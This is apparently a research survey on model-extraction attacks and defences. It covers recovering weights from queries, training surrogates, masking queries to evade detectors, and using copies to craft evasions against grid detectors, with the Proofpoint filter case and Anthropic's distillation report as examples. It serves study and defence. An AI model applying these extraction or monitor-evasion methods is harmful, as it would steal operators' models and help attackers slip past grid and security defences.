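An attacker may want a copy that does the job well, gives the same answers as the original, or has the same weights. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains that these aims can conflict. Suppose a detector is right on 90% of inputs. A thief who wants to use it for free cares about accuracy and would be happy if the copy corrected the detector's mistakes. But a copy that is also 90% accurate could err on entirely different inputs, and the two models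 would then disagree on 20% of inputs. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy and the target agree, mistakes included.

The strictest achievable aim is functional equivalence, where the copy matches the target on every possible input. Attackers usually pursue it by recovering the model's weights. They can't identify the exact original weights from answers alone, because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU neuron and halving the weight on its output leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Any equivalent set of weights is just as useful to the attacker.

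Evasion requires a copy that agrees with the target model, above all near the decision boundary. Ordinary readings mostly lie far from the boundary, so a copy could agree with a detector on 99% of them and still put the boundary in the wrong place. Researchers can test for this by measuring how often adversarial examples made on the copy also fool the target, known as the transfer rate. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and compared 12 papers that reported transfer rates. The largest change these papers allowed to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, so their rates are not fairly comparable.

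### Three answers that reveal a whole model

The simplest case needs no training at all. A logistic regression with two inputs gives the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b)}} .$$

Taking $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ undoes the curve and leaves $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$, so every answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias.

| Input | Answer | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
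| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | $b = 0$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.881 | 2 | $w_1 = 2$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | $w_2 = -1$ |

A logistic model with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ answers are needed to copy it. For a detector that reads 100 sensors, that would be 101 answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried this on Amazon's prediction service, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied one model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes. Both copies matched their targets on every input tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, \$0.50 per 1,000 queries, either attack would have cost less than a dollar.

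Decision trees have no such equations to solve, but the confidence score often differs from one end point to another, so it can identify the path an input took. An attacker changes one feature of the input at a time and watches for the score to change. Tramèr and colleagues copied two trees on another service, BigML, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

A service that returns only a "yes" or "no" label is harder to copy. In the example, the answer changes where $2x_1 = x_2$. An attacker can start with one input on each side of that line and repeatedly test the midpoint. Twenty queries locate a crossing to within about a millionth of the starting distance, and two crossings determine the line. The attacker can't tell from the labels whether the weights are (2, −1) or (20, −10), but doesn't need to if the goal is only to find where the answer changes. For more complex models, Tramèr and colleagues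 needed up to 100 times as many queries with labels alone as with scores.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

The most general method, which works for almost any type of model, is to collect inputs, record the target's answer to each, and train a surrogate on the pairs. This is faster when the target returns confidence scores, because "70% fault, 30% normal" shows roughly how far an input is from the decision boundary, which "fault" alone does not.

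An attacker who chooses queries well needs far fewer of them. Suppose a detector raises an alarm above some threshold between 0 and 1,000. Finding that threshold to within 1 unit takes about ten queries if each one tests the middle of the remaining range, but around 2,000 if the attacker picks values at random. Active learning applies the same idea to larger models by querying the inputs on which the current surrogate is least certain.

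Unlabelled data can replace many queries. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' tests, the attacker had the CIFAR-10 training images but not their labels. A surrogate that also learned from the unlabelled images agreed with the target on 88.8% of test images after 250 queries. A surrogate trained only on the queried images needed 4,000 queries to reach 87.4%.

An attacker without suitable data can use unrelated images or train a generator to invent inputs. Training a generator should take many more queries because it starts by producing noise. For a grid, a power-flow simulator could supply realistic readings from the start. Oliynyk and colleagues think the most practical case may be an attacker with similar but not identical data, yet researchers have studied this case least.

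The number of queries also depends on how complex the target is and how precise a copy the attacker wants. An attacker who builds the surrogate from a public pre-trained model doesn't have to train it from scratch. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) reports that knowing the target's architecture isn't always necessary but raises fidelity.

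Chance in training limits how closely a surrogate can match its target. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the target's exact training data and settings for a task with small pictures of clothing. The copies agreed with the target on only about 93% of test images, even when the attacker also knew the random starting weights and the order of the data. On images altered to fool the target, which matter most for evasion, agreement was between 65% and 74%.

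Queries can also miss rare behaviour. Jagielski and colleagues prove that a network nine neurons wide can respond to only about one input in 17 million, if each input feature has 256 possible values. A copy of a plant detector could match it on everyday readings but fail to reproduce its response to an unusual combination of faults.

### Reading weights from the bends in a network

To get past that limit, an attacker can calculate the weights directly. A ReLU network's output changes linearly with its input as long as no neuron switches on or off. The slope changes only where a neuron switches, and the size of the change reveals that neuron's weights.

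Suppose a network contains the neuron $\max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$, whose output is multiplied by 3 in the final score. One point where it switches on is (1, 1). Crossing from the inactive side to the active side there changes the slope of the score by 6 along $x_1$ and −3 along $x_2$. An attacker can measure these changes by comparing scores at closely spaced inputs, and learns from them that the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. If the weights are taken as 2 and −1, the bias must be −1, because the neuron's sum is zero at (1, 1).

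The signs are harder to find because $\max(0, z)$ and $\max(0, -z)$ bend at the same place by the same amount, and the rest of the network can offset the difference between them. The attacker therefore has to work out separately which side of each bend is active. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate what enters the second layer and repeat the process there.

Jagielski and colleagues used this approach on networks with one hidden layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended it to deeper networks using ideas from code-breaking, because ciphers also alternate linear and non-linear steps. Extracting the largest network, which had about 100,000 parameters, took about 3 million queries. But the search for the signs took exponential time, so each additional neuron in a layer could double the work.

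Another group solved the sign problem in 2024 for a network with eight hidden layers, but assumed that the attacker already knew the size of every weight. In practice, nobody could reliably get past the third layer. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, found two reasons. Some neurons were inactive at most of the bends the attacker had found, so the weights on their outputs stayed unknown. The attack also mistook bends from deeper layers for bends in the layer it was working on. After fixing both problems, they copied entire networks with eight layers of eight neurons. The error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space.

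### From raw scores to labels only

All of that work assumed that the target returns its raw scores to 64-bit precision, which few services do. An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure the slope but can still find the decision boundary, which also bends wherever it crosses a point at which a neuron switches. The attacker can follow the boundary, testing which label lies on each side, until its direction changes.

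In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) presented the first label-only extraction method whose running time grows as a fixed power of the network's size. They reported extracting 935,370 parameters from an image classifier, whereas earlier label-only attacks had extracted only four neurons.

That figure comes from an experiment that used the target's real weights for steps an actual attacker would have to do with queries. It also left out the time needed to sort the bends by neuron. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, estimate that the original sorting method would have taken about 94 years for that network's first layer alone. Their method recovered the layer in just over six hours, though they still used the real weights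 to find the bends.

In October 2025, Ito, Miura and Todo raised a more basic objection in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). They trained networks with 20 layers and found neurons that almost never switched on or off. The chance of seeing the rarest ones switch fell exponentially with depth. The attack can safely ignore a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing, but a neuron that is always on affects every later layer while leaving no bend to find, so ignoring it spoils the rest of the copy.

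An attacker can partly work around an always-on neuron. Because the neuron behaves like a plain linear formula, the attacker can fold its effect into the next layer and recover the combination from the bends there. The copy then matches the target until an input switches that neuron off.

In September 2026, the same team published a complete label-only attack on trained networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). They copied four networks that classify small pictures of digits or clothing, each with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs, and the copies agreed with their targets 98.5% to 100% of the time.

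The test measured agreement on random noise, but a neuron that rarely responds to noise might respond often to real pictures, so agreement could be lower in actual use. The test also doesn't settle the October 2025 objection for deep networks, because none of the four networks had an always-on neuron.

Most of these attacks also assume that the attacker knows the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) removed that assumption for convolutional networks. A neuron in such a network takes input from only a small patch of the image, so most of its recovered weights are zero. The pattern of zeros shows the size of the patch and how far the patch shifts from one neuron to the next. The method recovered every tested architecture exactly, whether the attacker saw raw scores or labels, but the networks had only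 two or three convolutional layers.

The table shows how long the queries for some of these attacks would take at 1,000 answers per second.

| Target | Answers used | Queries | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Raw scores | 1.5 million | 24 minutes | Liu and colleagues |
| LeNet-5, convolutional layers | Raw scores | 164 million | 2 days | Chen and colleagues |
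| LeNet-5, convolutional layers | Labels | 2.1 billion | 24 days | Chen and colleagues |
| Four hidden layers of 16 | Labels | 5.3 billion | 2 months | Ito and colleagues |
| Six hidden layers of 16 | Labels | 106 billion | 3.3 years | Ito and colleagues |

Copying LeNet-5, a digit classifier from the 1990s, took about thirteen times as many queries when its scores were withheld. Withholding scores slows an attacker down but doesn't prevent the attack.

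### How deployed models compare

Each six-layer network has about 14,000 parameters, so the attack used about 7.5 million queries per network. Language models in trading agents have billions of parameters and a different structure. Direct weight recovery also requires very precise arithmetic and the ability to send any numbers, including impossible ones. A grid detector receives only values that meters can report, and these are often rounded. Many of the detectors in the studies above are random forests, which have no ReLU neurons.

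Some grid models are closer than others to the kind these attacks can copy. The networks that suit verification are small, fully connected and made of ReLU neurons, which the attacks also require. These networks have hundreds of neurons per layer and are still much larger than those in the September 2026 test, but an operator who verifies such a model should avoid giving outsiders unlimited access to its raw outputs. Anyone who can read the scores of a linear or logistic model can already copy it easily.

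A surrogate attack is the more realistic threat to other models, since it works even when the answers are rounded, the architecture is unknown or the model is large. Its difficulty depends on how many answers the attacker can get, and these can come from sources other than a public query interface.

### Explanations and market prices as answers

Many operators show an explanation next to a model's output, such as how strongly each input affected it. Some explanations are computed from the gradient, which reveals far more about the model than a score does. For the logistic model above, the gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the weights. At (0, 0) the score is 0.5 and the gradient is (0.5, −0.25). The score makes $p(1-p)$ equal to 0.25, and dividing the gradient by 0.25 gives the weights (2, −1). The score also gives the bias, which is 0, so an attacker who sees the gradient needs one answer instead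 of three.

Sánchez Collado (2026) argues in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* that European transparency rules will give outside auditors and system integrators access to explanations of grid models, and that any of them could leak the explanations or suffer a break-in. There is little evidence on how much access to explanations helps an attacker. Oliynyk and colleagues found no attack on image classifiers in which the attacker combined explanations with realistic substitute data.

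Each small purchase by the Norwegian day traders was in effect a query to Timber Hill's program, and the new price was the answer. The traders needed only a few trades to learn the program's rule. A more complex program would be harder to copy this way, because other traders' orders also move the price and nobody can return the market to an earlier state to repeat a query. Queries also cost money when they are real trades, although watching how a program responds to other people's orders is free.

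### Models on devices and stolen files

An attacker may be able to buy a protective relay or sensor that contains a learned model, then query the model for months without anyone noticing. If the weights can be read from the device's memory, the attacker can copy the model without querying it.

Encrypting the stored weights doesn't completely prevent copying, since a chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions and timing can depend on the numbers it is processing. Jagielski and colleagues describe earlier work that recovered networks of almost any depth by measuring a processor's power use. *SNIFF* (2020) studies fault attacks, which disturb a chip during a calculation and extract information from the resulting errors. These methods avoid the limits on what a model's ordinary answers can reveal.

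An intruder or a dishonest employee can also steal the model file. Vendors, contractors and cloud backups may hold copies, and if a vendor sells one model to twenty utilities, a theft from any of them exposes the other nineteen. Sánchez Collado demonstrated a way to get such a file out unnoticed by hiding a detector's details in images that security teams routinely share. The hidden data barely affected the detector's accuracy on those images.

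### How closed a control-room model is

A control-room detector is much harder to query than a public service. The attacker first has to get access to the meters or the network. Even then, the attacker can set only the raw readings, not the inputs that the model computes from them, and usually can't see the model's score.

Operators' actions can still reveal the model's answers. Sánchez Collado simulated an attacker inside a substation network who labelled traffic by whether the operators responded to it, for instance by restarting a server, and trained a surrogate for the detector on those labels. The attacker also knew how the detector built its inputs, perhaps from an insider. The surrogate was good enough to show which inputs the detector relied on, but the test didn't measure how often the surrogate and the detector agreed.

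Speed is a further obstacle. If a detector checks the grid once a minute, 4,000 answers take almost three days and 5.3 billion take about 10,000 years. The useful answers are also conspicuous. To find the boundary, an attacker needs inputs on both sides of it, and every input on the far side sets off an alarm that somebody may investigate. (Monitoring queries to a public service aims for a similar effect.)

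An attacker may need few answers from the model, or none. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a large image classifier on 1.3 million public pictures. Copies trained on the classifier's answers agreed with it 96.2% of the time. Models of the same design trained on the public labels, without querying the classifier, agreed 95.1% of the time. Both figures use a lenient measure that allows five guesses per picture. An attacker who steals or simulates a year of grid readings could likewise train a stand-in for a detector without querying it.

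## Defences against copying

Every useful answer reveals something about the model, so an owner can slow copying but can't rule it out. *OML* (2024), which proposes models that customers can hold but run only with the owner's permission, proves that no such scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and answers. Owners can still make each answer less informative or harder to get, and try to detect copying before it is finished.

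### Returning labels or rounded scores

The simplest defence is to return less detailed outputs, but rounding alone is easy to undo. Suppose the logistic model described earlier, with weights (2, −1), rounds its probabilities to one decimal place. At (1, 0) it returns 0.9 instead of 0.881, so the attacker calculates a weight of 2.20 instead of 2. But the attacker can vary the first input alone to find where the output jumps from 0.8 to 0.9. The unrounded probability there is 0.85, so $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is 1.735. The jump is at 0.867, and dividing 1.735 by 0.867 recovers the weight of 2.0. The search takes about 20 extra queries.

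In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) measured how much such limits hinder an attacker who trains a surrogate. The attacker knew the target's architecture and the defence, sent the target up to 50,000 pictures from a different collection, and tried several ways of learning from its answers. The table shows the accuracy of the best surrogate. The last column gives the results for their own defence, which alters the scores the target returns.

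| Target | Target's accuracy | No defence | Rounded scores | Labels only | ModelGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (256 kinds of object) | 85.7% | 83.0% | 81.8% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| CUB200 (200 bird species) | 82.2% | 71.3% | 66.3% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 66.0% | 64.8% | 61.2% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 87.9% | 87.4% | 86.2% | 85.4% |

When the model returned only labels, the copy did 18 points worse on birds but less than 2 points worse on CIFAR-10. Scores probably help a copyist most when there are many classes, because they show which wrong classes the model rated as likely. A grid detector that outputs only "normal" or "attack" is closer to the CIFAR-10 case, so hiding its scores may do little to stop an attacker from training a surrogate. Hiding scores does more to hinder direct weight recovery, which took thirteen times as many queries on LeNet-5 without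 them.

Withholding confidence scores also prevents honest users from using them. For example, a control room that ranks its alarms by confidence would have to treat them all alike.

### Altering the scores within a limit

Some defences still return scores but distort them, usually without changing the top answer. Many of these fail once the attacker knows the method. One defence that Tang and colleagues tested on Caltech256 cut the copy's accuracy to 66.2% when the attacker used the altered scores as they were. Another attacker, who knew the defence, ran it on many possible true scores, found those that would have produced the altered scores, and averaged them. That attacker's copy reached 82.8%, almost as much as with no defence.

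ModelGuard makes that average less useful by returning the same altered answer for many different sets of true scores. For each class, it keeps an ordered list of past answers. Given a new input, it returns the first answer on the list that is close enough to the true scores. If none is, it adds the true scores to the end of the list. Searching the list in order ensures that the same input always gets the same answer. If later additions could change an answer, the attacker would learn from the change that the true scores lie near the border between two groups of scores.

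Altered scores counted as "close enough" if the changes to all of them added up to at most 1.0. With two classes, that allows 99% confidence to become 51%. Honest users still get the correct label, but the scores are much less reliable. In these tests, the copy was about as accurate as one trained on labels alone, so the method is worthwhile mainly for users who need scores but can accept rough ones.

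Adding fresh random errors to each answer is weaker still. If a service gives the wrong label 20% of the time, an attacker can ask the same question 15 times and take the majority answer, which will be wrong less than once in 200 tries. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that, for yes-or-no models, this kind of defence raises the number of queries needed by only a logarithmic factor.

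Repeating a query doesn't help an attacker find the correct answer if the service chooses its answer by a fair coin toss. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, analyse a service that does this for some inputs, such as those near the decision boundary. If these inputs make up 10% of queries, honest users get a wrong answer 5% of the time. Under certain conditions, a copy trained in the usual way is also wrong 5% of the time, so the defence harms honest users as much as it harms the attacker. The proof covers only ordinary training. An attacker who repeats queries can see where the answers become random, and could guess that the boundary runs through the middle of that zone.

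Badly chosen distortions can hurt honest users more than the attacker. In one of Xian and colleagues' simulations, honest users got the right answer 86% of the time, while the attacker's copy agreed with the undistorted model 92% of the time. The errors were spread evenly on both sides of the boundary and mostly cancelled out in training. With a milder distortion and an attacker whose queries fell mostly on one side of the boundary, the figures were 98% and 90%.

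A newer approach, from 2025, builds the protection into training. The defender simulates a copyist by modifying its own data to resemble attack queries, then trains a group of varied models to answer honest inputs well while giving the copyist answers that are of little use for training a copy. Unlike some earlier defences, this one does not assume that attack queries look unusual. Its drawbacks are that it requires running several models and that a real copyist may learn differently from the simulated one.

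### Making answers harder to get

A rate limit caps the number of answers per client. *OML* uses learning theory to derive a ceiling on that number. To stop an attacker from getting within an error of $\varepsilon$ of the target, the owner must release fewer than

$$N = c\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

answers, where $d$ measures the complexity of the model, $\delta$ is a small failure probability and $c$ is a constant. The ceiling is a hundred times higher for an error of 1% than for an error of 10%, so a limit loose enough to stop only near-perfect copies lets rough ones through. The formula also assumes random inputs. An attacker who chooses queries well needs fewer, and the safe limit is then lower.

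Charging for queries can cost an honest customer more than a thief, because the customer may need more answers. A utility that checks its grid once a minute uses about 526,000 answers a year. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' tests, the attacker needed 4,000 to build a reasonable surrogate model. At ten cents per answer, the attacker would pay \$400 and the utility over \$52,000 a year.

Proof of work requires the client's computer to solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. The server can check the solution almost instantly. A one-second puzzle would add just over an hour to those 4,000 queries, but over 3,000 years of processor time to the 106 billion queries used to extract the six-layer networks. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes setting harder puzzles for queries that reveal more about the model. Attackers can respond by renting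 computers or by sticking to ordinary-looking queries, which get easier puzzles. Relays and fast trading programs can't wait a second for an answer, so the method suits only slower services.

All these limits apply per client, but an attacker can pose as many clients. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its language model, Claude. That averages fewer than 700 per account. They bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

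Anthropic responded with stricter identity checks on the account types most often abused, such as those for education and start-ups. These checks slow down honest newcomers. They are much easier to run for a vendor with twenty utilities as customers than for a public service with millions of users.

### Spotting a copyist in the traffic

A service can also look for signs of copying in its clients' queries. PRADA, an early detector from 2019, checks whether the distances between a client's queries follow the bell curve typical of normal use. It was designed for images and does not work well on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) found in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* that PRADA flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of ordinary users.

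Their own detector, published in June 2026 for language-model services, judges queries in bulk, since a single extraction query often looks harmless. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares a window of 1,500 incoming queries with samples of past normal traffic. The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)} .$$

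Here $k$ is the similarity of two queries, from 0 to 1, and a bar denotes an average. $x$ and $x'$ are normal queries, and $y$ and $y'$ are queries from the window. Suppose the average similarity is 0.5 between normal queries, 0.7 between attack queries, and 0.4 between a normal query and an attack query. A window containing only attack queries then scores 0.5 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4, while a window of normal queries scores about 0.

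The defender sets the alarm threshold by comparing normal samples with one another, so the method needs no examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues tested it on fourteen pairings of attack queries with normal ones. They also adapted older methods to the same task, including PRADA and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far each query is from the normal average.

| Share of attack queries in the window | New detector | Mahalanobis distance | Adapted PRADA |
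|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

Diluted attacks are hard to detect because the detector's score depends on the square of the attack's share. In the example, a share of 10% lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.004, and a share of 5% lowers it to 0.001, which random variation can easily hide.

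Splitting an attack across accounts is therefore not enough to hide it. In further tests on five of the pairings, the detector caught nearly all pure attack traffic even with windows of 100 queries. But when normal queries were added to cut the attack's share to 5%, it caught only 1.2% with windows of 100 and 74.4% with windows of 1,500. An account that sends 700 queries can't fill the larger window, so the defender has to pool queries from several accounts. On a busy service, pooling dilutes the attack with other customers' queries, so the attacker doesn't need to add normal ones. Liu and colleagues imitated this by mixing queries and did not simulate separate accounts.

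An attacker can also choose queries that resemble normal ones. In a test on film reviews, this reduced detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but the copy's agreement with the target also fell, from 78% to 70%. A better attacker might lose less of that agreement.

Past traffic can already contain attacks. When 5% of the supposedly normal reference queries came from an attacker, the detector missed almost every window in which the attacker sent 5% of the queries, and it raised false alarms on 63% of normal windows. This is another form of poisoning, and an attacker who starts slowly could cause it before anyone knows to look for an attack.

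### When extraction queries look honest

A better statistical test may not solve the problem. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) considers defences that try to detect copying from a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches copyists and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a service could block nobody to be complete or block everybody to be sound.

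Karchmer proved that no efficient defence of this type can have both properties for every model that can be computed by a decision tree whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. The proof uses a method for disguising queries that Canetti and Karchmer introduced in *Covert Learning* (2021).

The disguise is easiest to see with a parity model. Its input is a string of 0s and 1s, and its output is 1 if an odd number of 1s fall in certain secret positions. Suppose these are positions 1 and 3 of a three-digit string. An attacker could test position 1 by sending 100, but a monitor might notice such a tidy query. Strings can be added digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0, and the model's answers add up in the same way. The attacker can therefore do the following:

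1. Send random strings, such as 011 and 110. The model answers 1 to both.
2. Secretly pick some of them, here both, and add them to make a mask, 101.
3. Add the mask to the real query, 100, and send the result, 001. The model answers 1.
4. Remove the mask by adding the two earlier answers. 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so position 1 matters.

Real strings would be much longer, and the attacker would also flip a few digits of each mask at random. The flips prevent a monitor from working out the mask with ordinary algebra. To tell the masked queries from random strings, the monitor would have to solve a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN). The best known algorithm takes time of about $2^{n/\log n}$ for strings of length $n$, according to *Lecture 19*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Ozer and Yun, 2026), which quickly becomes impractical as $n$ grows.

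The flips also add errors to the attacker's answers. For parity models, the errors are rare enough for the attacker to correct. For decision trees, single answers are unreliable, so the attacker combines many of them to find the small groups of inputs that matter most. The attacker then builds an approximate copy from those groups. The result for trees needs the stronger assumption that LPN stays hard even for algorithms whose running time grows faster than any power of $n$ but slower than exponentially.

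Giving false answers to suspicious clients does not solve this problem either. Canetti and Karchmer show how an attacker who already has some correct answers can mix disguised test queries in with the others. The monitor cannot tell which queries are tests, so it cannot falsify the useful answers without risking detection.

The result concerns only what a monitor can learn from queries, so it doesn't rule out strictly limiting the number of queries or using other evidence. Anthropic traced its copyists partly through their IP addresses and request metadata. The proof also doesn't establish how many queries an attack on a particular detector would take, and that number could be impractically large.

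Masked queries also look like random strings, which hides them only if honest clients send similar ones. Random meter readings would violate the power-flow equations, so a grid operator could reject them without affecting honest clients. Karchmer extended the method to some other kinds of input, but the model can depend on only a few of the input values, and the values must still be independent of one another, which grid readings are not.

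Some models are hard to copy even without a monitor. Ozer and Yun explain that a ReLU network with enough layers can imitate a pseudorandom function, whose outputs reveal nothing useful to an efficient attacker. There is no reason to think ordinary training produces such networks.

### Watermarks and ownership tests

A watermark helps a model's owner prove that another model was copied from it. The owner trains the model to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, then checks whether a suspected copy gives the same answers. With 20 secret inputs and ten possible answers, an unrelated model that had a one-in-ten chance of matching each odd answer would match 15 or more about once in 100 billion tries.

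A watermark can identify a copy only if the copy inherits the model's odd answers to the secret inputs, and a copyist's queries will probably never include those inputs. Designers therefore try to tie the watermark to the model's ordinary behaviour, so that a copyist cannot learn that behaviour without also learning the watermark. In a grid detector, a watermark is also a security risk, because it is in effect a backdoor that the owner planted, and anyone who discovers it knows some inputs on which the detector errs.

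Ownership tests check for similarities between two models that arise without a watermark, such as shared mistakes. High agreement alone is weak evidence of copying, because in Jagielski and colleagues' test on public images, models trained without querying the target model agreed with it almost as often as copies did.

All these tests need access to the suspected copy, which makes them useful against a competitor who sells one. They do little against an attacker who wants a surrogate for preparing evasion attacks, because the attacker can keep it on their own computer and never let anyone else query it. The first thing the operator can examine is then a falsified reading, not the model. Tang and colleagues note that watermarks prevent neither private use nor later attacks.

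### What suits a control room or a trading desk

A grid operator can usually keep its detector's scores and explanations inside the control room, and should show them only to staff who need them. If a vendor runs the detector as an online service, rate limits and identity checks are easy to apply because the customers are few and their normal use is predictable. Deliberately wrong answers are a poor choice here, because answering at random near the decision boundary would hide the boundary partly by letting some real attacks through.

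The operator's actions still reveal labels. In Sánchez Collado's simulation, an intruder inferred them by watching for restarted servers. Staff can investigate some alarms without a visible response, or make non-urgent changes at fixed times, so that an intruder cannot easily tell which input caused which action. A relay that has to disconnect a line immediately cannot hide or delay its response.

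A trading firm has more to lose from a copy. Xian and colleagues point out that market data is public, so the algorithm is the valuable part. The firm cannot charge rivals for watching its orders or limit how many they see. It can vary the size and timing of orders and send them through several brokers, which makes it harder to tell which orders belong to the same program. This costs money when the varied order is worse than the original, and it does little to hide a program that sets most of the prices in a thinly traded share. The better protection in that case is a pricing rule that would be safe even if everyone knew it. Timber Hill's program would have been much harder to exploit if its price changes had depended on the size of each trade.

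## Attack and defence once the attacker holds a copy

An attacker with a copy of the model can test inputs on it in private and send the live system only those that fool the copy. Without a copy, the attacker has to test on the live system, where the defender can see failed attempts, each trial order can cost money, and each trial reading can set off an alarm.

The copy is also much faster to work with. A detector that checks the grid once a minute needs more than eight hours to process 500 trial inputs. If the copy is a small network that takes a tenth of a millisecond per evaluation, it can score a million inputs in under two minutes. The attacker can read the copy's scores and gradients even if the owner hides the original's.

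Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) stress in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* that false readings have to get past both the grid's detector and an experienced operator. An attacker can't learn from a copy of the detector what the operator would notice.

### How a copy changes the odds

Suppose a defender has a 1% chance of noticing each live try, independently of the others. A search that needs 500 live tries then has a $0.99^{500}$ chance of going unnoticed, or about 0.7%.

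An attacker with a copy of the model can search for attacks offline. If 30% of the attacks that fool the copy also fool the original, five live tries have an 83% chance ($1 - 0.7^5$) of succeeding at least once and a 95% chance of going unnoticed. With a worse copy, whose attacks transfer only 5% of the time, the attacker needs 35 tries for the same chance of success.

| Method | Live tries | Succeeds at least once | Stays unnoticed |
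|---|---|---|---|
| Search on the live system | 500 | at the end of the search | 0.7% |
| Copy with 30% transfer | 5 | 83% | 95% |
| Copy with 5% transfer | 35 | 83% | 70% |

These figures leave out the queries needed to build the copy. If that took 4,000 live queries and each had a 1% chance of being noticed, the defender would almost certainly catch the attacker before the attack began. Copying helps the attacker when the queries look ordinary (if each has a 0.001% chance of being noticed, all 4,000 go unnoticed 96% of the time), or when the attacker has stolen the model or bought a device that contains it.

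When the target is itself an alarm, a failed evasion sets it off, which changes the attacker's odds. Suppose staff investigate half of all alarms and an investigation ends the attack. If 30% of evasions developed on the copy also work on the real detector, an attacker who keeps trying has a 46% chance of succeeding before an investigation. A search on the live detector that set off just twelve alarms would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of escaping investigation. A copy therefore helps the attacker even more against a control-room detector than against a silent one, although the defender still stops more than half of the attacks that use a copy.

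### The copied Proofpoint filter

Will Pearce and Nick Landers of Silent Break Security demonstrated the whole sequence on a commercial email filter at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019. Their published code (Pearce and Landers, 2019, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*) used the filter's own scores to train a copy of it.

Proofpoint's filter wrote several scores into each email's header for the customer receiving the email. If the address did not exist, some customers' mail servers returned the email to its sender with the scores still in the header. An outsider could therefore send emails to invented addresses at those customers and read the scores.

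According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of the record in MITRE ATLAS, the researchers then compared the scores and picked one that tracked the filter's overall rating of an email. It ran from about 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, ignoring their order.

They then searched the copy, without using Proofpoint's system, for words that strongly influenced the score. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were associated with good scores, while "software", "99" and "unsub" were associated with bad ones. They used these findings to write emails that got better scores from the real filter.

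The US vulnerability database listed the weakness in March 2020. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated it 3.7 out of 10, or low severity. The copied engine checked only for spam, not viruses, and the copied score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block mail. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient in real time.

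Proofpoint's reply makes it unclear how many of the emails would have reached a typical customer's inbox. According to the ATLAS record, they bypassed the live system, but a better intermediate score does not guarantee delivery, and neither account gives a success rate. The demonstration is firm evidence that what an attacker learns from a rough copy can work against the original, but weaker evidence that it can defeat a product with several layers of defence.

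The fixes took little effort. Customers could reject invalid addresses before the message reached their mail servers, or remove the scores from the header. Proofpoint said removing the scores did not affect filtering.

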